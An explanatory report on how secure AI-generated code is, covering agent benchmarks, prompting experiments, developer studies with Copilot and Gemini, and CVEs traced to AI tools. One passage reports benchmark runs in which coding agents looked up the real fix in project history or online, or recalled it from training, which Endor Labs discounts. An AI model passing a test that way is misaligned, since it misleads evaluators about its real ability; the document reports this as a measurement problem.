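| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

The agents improved a lot in 2026. Claude Code's functional-and-secure rate with Opus models nearly quadrupled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Codex's rate did not improve from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but then rose 14 points with GPT-6 Astra, which is too large a gain to be chance on this many tasks. The three-point difference between Astra and Fable 5.1 could easily be chance, because each agent tries each task only once.

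More than half of the working features are still vulnerable, even with the best models. The gap between the share of features that work and the share that are also secure hasn't narrowed for Codex either. It was 47.5 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 48 with Astra, because Astra completed many more tasks. On CWEval, GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of only 13 points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

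Scores also depend on the agent software. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), Compagna reports that Fable 5 scored 29% in the Cursor agent, nearly ten points more than in Claude Code. Comparisons between models are most reliable when the models run in the same agent, though an update to that agent could still account for part of a gain.

Contamination is a bigger problem here than in CWEval because the real fixes are public. Endor Labs looks for runs in which an agent found the fix in the project's history or online, or recalled it from training, and doesn't count them as successes. Compagna reports 38 confirmed cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Codex blocks most ways of looking up a fix, so these counts depend on the agent software as well as the model. Endor Labs has probably missed some recalled fixes. The correction could also be too harsh, because an agent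 that looked up a fix might have worked it out unaided.

Ilya Kabanov tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from SusVibes and from CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short snippets. The security company Checkmarx funded the study but says it had no influence on the tests or conclusions. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the models solved 83–95% of the tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation. Only 24–36% of answers both worked and avoided the security flaw their task was built around. Endor Labs measured somewhat lower security for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, perhaps because it discounts fixes that models recall from memory.

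### Asking for secure code

Asking a model for secure code helps more in some tests than in others. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with vague or risky requests, such as one for a login service that didn't mention password protection. More than 56% of each model's programs were vulnerable. Adding security guidance to the prompts cut the vulnerability rate by 37 to 45%, depending on the model. But the researchers judged the code by static analysis and expert review without checking that it worked, so they may have counted some broken programs as secure. When the request itself conflicted with good security practice, adding the guidance changed 19% of outputs from secure to vulnerable.

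Security prompts have a much smaller effect when the code also has to work. In the SusVibes experiments, the agents had already received a general reminder to consider security. When Zhao and colleagues also told SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of tasks with working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks. When the agent instead had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, that share was 14.5%, but the share of features that worked fell from 57% to 50%. The agent picked about seven weaknesses per task and still often missed the right one.

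Kabanov's results are similar for simple instructions and better for structured ones. According to Lagonsin, asking for good security practice added one to eight points on the repository tasks. Telling the models to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. Requiring them to write a threat model first, listing likely attacks and defences, raised the functional-and-secure rate to 43 to 49%, and a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47 to 56%. These extra steps required four to five times as much computing. In several cases a model named the right defence in its plan but left it out of the code, which suggests that knowing about a flaw is not enough to prevent it.

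## Developers using assistants, and flaws found in real projects

The tests described so far used code as the model wrote it. But developers can edit or reject an assistant's suggestions, so researchers have also compared programmers who use an assistant with those who don't.

### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short security tasks. Two thirds were undergraduates, and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant running OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The table covers five tasks because the researchers dropped a sixth one as too vague.

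| Task | Secure with assistant | Secure without | Typical mistake with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | A cipher that is trivial to break |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | Weak random numbers |
| Open files in one directory only (Python) | 12% | 29% | Following links that lead out of the directory |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | SQL injection |
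| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% | Numbers too large for their type |

On the directory task, one participant asked the assistant for code that would refuse files outside `/safedir`. The participant accepted the assistant's code, which checked only that the path started with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes that check but points to a file outside the directory.

Perry and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that assisted participants wrote significantly less secure code. After they adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for testing several tasks, they found no significant difference on any single task. Across all tasks, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The paper also reports the SQL result inconsistently. The share of the control group that wrote queries open to injection is 7% in the text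 but 21% in the table, compared with 36% of the assisted group. The control group had 14 people, so the figure is either one person or three, and the difference between the groups is significant only if it was one.

Assisted participants also rated their answers as more secure than the control group did on every task. Those who trusted the assistant less tended to give more secure answers. On the directory task, assisted participants with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers, though only four people had secure answers.

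People who reworded their prompts, or supplied helper functions and the opening line of the function they wanted, were more likely to end up with secure code. Those who used the assistant's output as their next prompt often accepted the result, but it was less often secure. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written. People who know more about security probably write better prompts and also notice bad answers, so these results don't prove that rewording a prompt makes code safer. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for those without it.

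*Lost at C*, by Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), seems to suggest the opposite. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list. Half the students got short suggestions as they typed from code-cushman-001, a less powerful OpenAI model. Three of the researchers read every submission for flaws without knowing which group it came from.

The researchers report that assisted students produced severe flaws at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. Following a practice in medical trials, they chose 10% as the limit for how much worse the assisted group could do before they would call the assistant harmful; it is not a measured increase. Their statistical analysis ruled out a larger increase per line of code in functions that compiled, but narrowly failed to do so in functions that also passed their tests. In the sample, the assisted students had fewer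 severe flaws per line than the control group but slightly more per function (2.21 compared with 2.09).

The groups differed much more in total flaws than in flaw rate. Assisted students wrote 204 functions that compiled, and the control group wrote 139, so the assisted code contained 451 severe flaws and the control code 290. An assistant that barely changes the flaw rate can still add many flaws by helping people write more code.

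The two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depend on specific knowledge, such as which cipher is safe, and a participant who accepts a plausible wrong answer can miss the right one that a web search would have found. In the shopping list task, the most common flaw was a missing check for a null pointer, which students in both groups often forgot, so the assistant had less room to make things worse. Its suggestions supplied about a third of the assisted students' code and about a third of their flaws. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their only C task.

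### Newer experiments with working developers

Both of those experiments used models from 2022 or earlier. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork. Each wrote part of a small Python web application that lets users register, log in and manage a list of links. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working solutions for five flaws.

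| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Average number of flaws avoided | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |

In cross-site request forgery, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request that the user never intended.

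The developers with Gemini did slightly better on average, though the differences could be due to chance. They improved in password storage and SQL injection, with little change in cross-site scripting. Veracode's tests of models working alone show a similar pattern. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people in the control group who admitted to using AI, but could not check the rest. If some of the rest also used it, the real benefit is larger than the measured one.

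Programming experience made a significant difference. About five extra years raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23%, according to the paper's table, although its text also gives 43%. Security experience made no significant difference.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They had 44 professional developers complete two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4o and one without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let an application read a user's Gmail data through OAuth, which grants access without sharing a password.

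Copilot helped developers get the code working. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot succeeded, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took an average of 23 minutes instead of 62. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, none of the connection programs checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker with a valid certificate for another site could impersonate the server.

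"Fully secure" is a demanding standard. Mousavi and colleagues counted a program as flawed if it left the version of the encryption protocol to Java's default, even though recent versions of Java disable the outdated protocols by default. The missing certificate check is more clearly a flaw.

Few of the developers realised that their code was insecure. They described it as insecure for 3 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 8 of the 44 written without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Jost and colleagues also found that developers were nearly as confident with AI as without it. Overconfidence therefore seems common among developers generally, and the evidence that assistants make it worse comes mainly from Perry and colleagues' small sample.

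Only two of the developers in Mousavi and colleagues' study deliberately raised security with Copilot. The researchers later reopened 38 of the saved chats and asked Copilot to improve the code "based on security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 problems with the protocol version and 42% of the missing certificate checks. On the OAuth task, it didn't mention three of the flaws that every solution contained. Asking for a review takes little effort and is worth doing, but a developer who relies on it will still miss flaws.

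Both studies used chat and code-completion tools with models that probably date from around 2024. Their results may not apply to current agents, which write whole features with less human involvement.

### Comparing Copilot with human programmers

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) compared Copilot's code with human-written code. They collected 153 vulnerabilities that developers had introduced into open-source C and C++ projects. For each one, they deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, then had Copilot continue from there.

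Copilot repeated the original flaw in 51 of 153 cases (33.3%) and produced the developers' later fix in 39 (25.5%). In the other 63, its code matched neither. The researchers did not check any of the code for other flaws. These were public projects, so Copilot may have been trained on the flawed code, the fix or both.

Asare and colleagues conclude that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but their choice of cases can't support this. They used only cases where a person had introduced a security flaw, so the human failure rate was 100% across all 153 cases. A second programmer would probably have avoided some of the flaws too. A fair comparison would include places where people had written secure code, to see how often Copilot introduced a flaw there.

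*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) summarises a more even comparison by Chong and colleagues, who had GPT-4o solve programming problems in C and ran static analysis on its answers and on human ones. The model's code had 11.2% more security issues on exercises from the practice site LeetCode and 7.1% more on standard algorithms, often because it left out checks on the size of a buffer or a number. These differences are modest, and practice exercises are a poor guide to software that attackers can reach. Neither study shows that models write much safer or much more dangerous code than people do.

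### Copilot code on GitHub

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu, Liang and colleagues examined code that developers had chosen to keep. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and found 733 Python and JavaScript snippets that developers had credited to an AI tool, usually Copilot. Most of the code dates from 2022 and 2023. The researchers ran two static analyzers on each snippet and removed false alarms by hand. They found at least one security weakness in 27.3% of the snippets (29.5% for Python and 24.2% for JavaScript).

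This is lower than the 40% that Pearce and colleagues measured on their flaw-prone tasks, but the two figures aren't comparable. Fu and colleagues took whatever code developers had published and counted any weakness, often in whole files, and longer files are more likely to contain one.

Some of these weaknesses are probably harmless. The most common, at 18% of the total, was using predictable random numbers. This is a serious flaw in a password generator but doesn't matter in most games, and games made up 16% of the Python code. The count also includes ordinary bugs, such as code that never runs. Log injection, which nearly every model fails to prevent in benchmarks, accounted for only about 1% of the weaknesses, perhaps because few of these programs write untrusted text to a log.

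The sample is also unusual because it includes only developers who said in writing that they had used AI, and most of the projects are small and little known. Fu and colleagues did not analyse human-written code from similar projects, so the 27.3% can't show whether AI made the code less secure.

The researchers also tested whether Copilot Chat, then running GPT-4, could repair a sample of the flawed code. It removed 19.3% of the weaknesses with its built-in fix command and 55.5% when they pasted in the analyzer's warnings. This suggests that many of the flaws survived because nobody had pointed them out.

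### Counting published vulnerabilities

A weakness that an analyzer flags may never matter in practice. CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which are numbered public records of individual vulnerabilities in real software, are stronger evidence of harm. *Vibe Security Radar*, a project at Georgia Tech's SSLab, tries to identify the CVEs that AI-written code caused. Its name refers to "vibe coding", which means letting an AI tool write software with little human review.

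The project works backwards from each vulnerability to the change that introduced it. According to AppSec Labs in *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours*, the project then looks for more than 15 kinds of traces that AI tools leave, such as a bot's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. By 24 March 2026, it had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools and rated 43 of them high or critical.

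Several of these flaws let people do things they aren't authorized to do. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had a list of people allowed to message it on one chat service. It checked senders' display names against the list as well as their IDs, so anyone could message it by changing their display name to an approved person's ID. Tests built on short pieces of code rarely cover such flaws.

The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The previous eight months had only about 22 in total. But we can't calculate a vulnerability rate from these counts, because nobody knows how much AI-written code there is. Suppose AI tools wrote one million lines of published code in January and six million in March, with six vulnerabilities per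 million lines in both months. The count would rise from 6 to 36 with no change in security. If the tools had written 12 million lines in March, the same 36 vulnerabilities would mean that the rate had halved.

The count also misses most of the flaws introduced by AI-written code. The project had scanned 46,831 security advisories by 24 March, but only 24% of them came with a fix, which it presumably needs to trace a flaw to its origin. Many AI tools leave no trace in a project's history, and developers can delete the traces that others leave. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written. The team could confidently link only about 20 of those advisories to AI. Zhao describes the project's total as a lower bound and warns against reading it as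 a ratio.

Those 20 or so were still more than a quarter of the 74 cases that the project had confirmed by 20 March, so scrutiny of one project can noticeably change the total. Differences between tools are just as hard to interpret. Eight of the ten most recent entries on the project's page in late March named Claude Code, which by default adds a line crediting itself to the changes it makes. A tool that doesn't add such a line could cause just as many vulnerabilities and never appear on the list.
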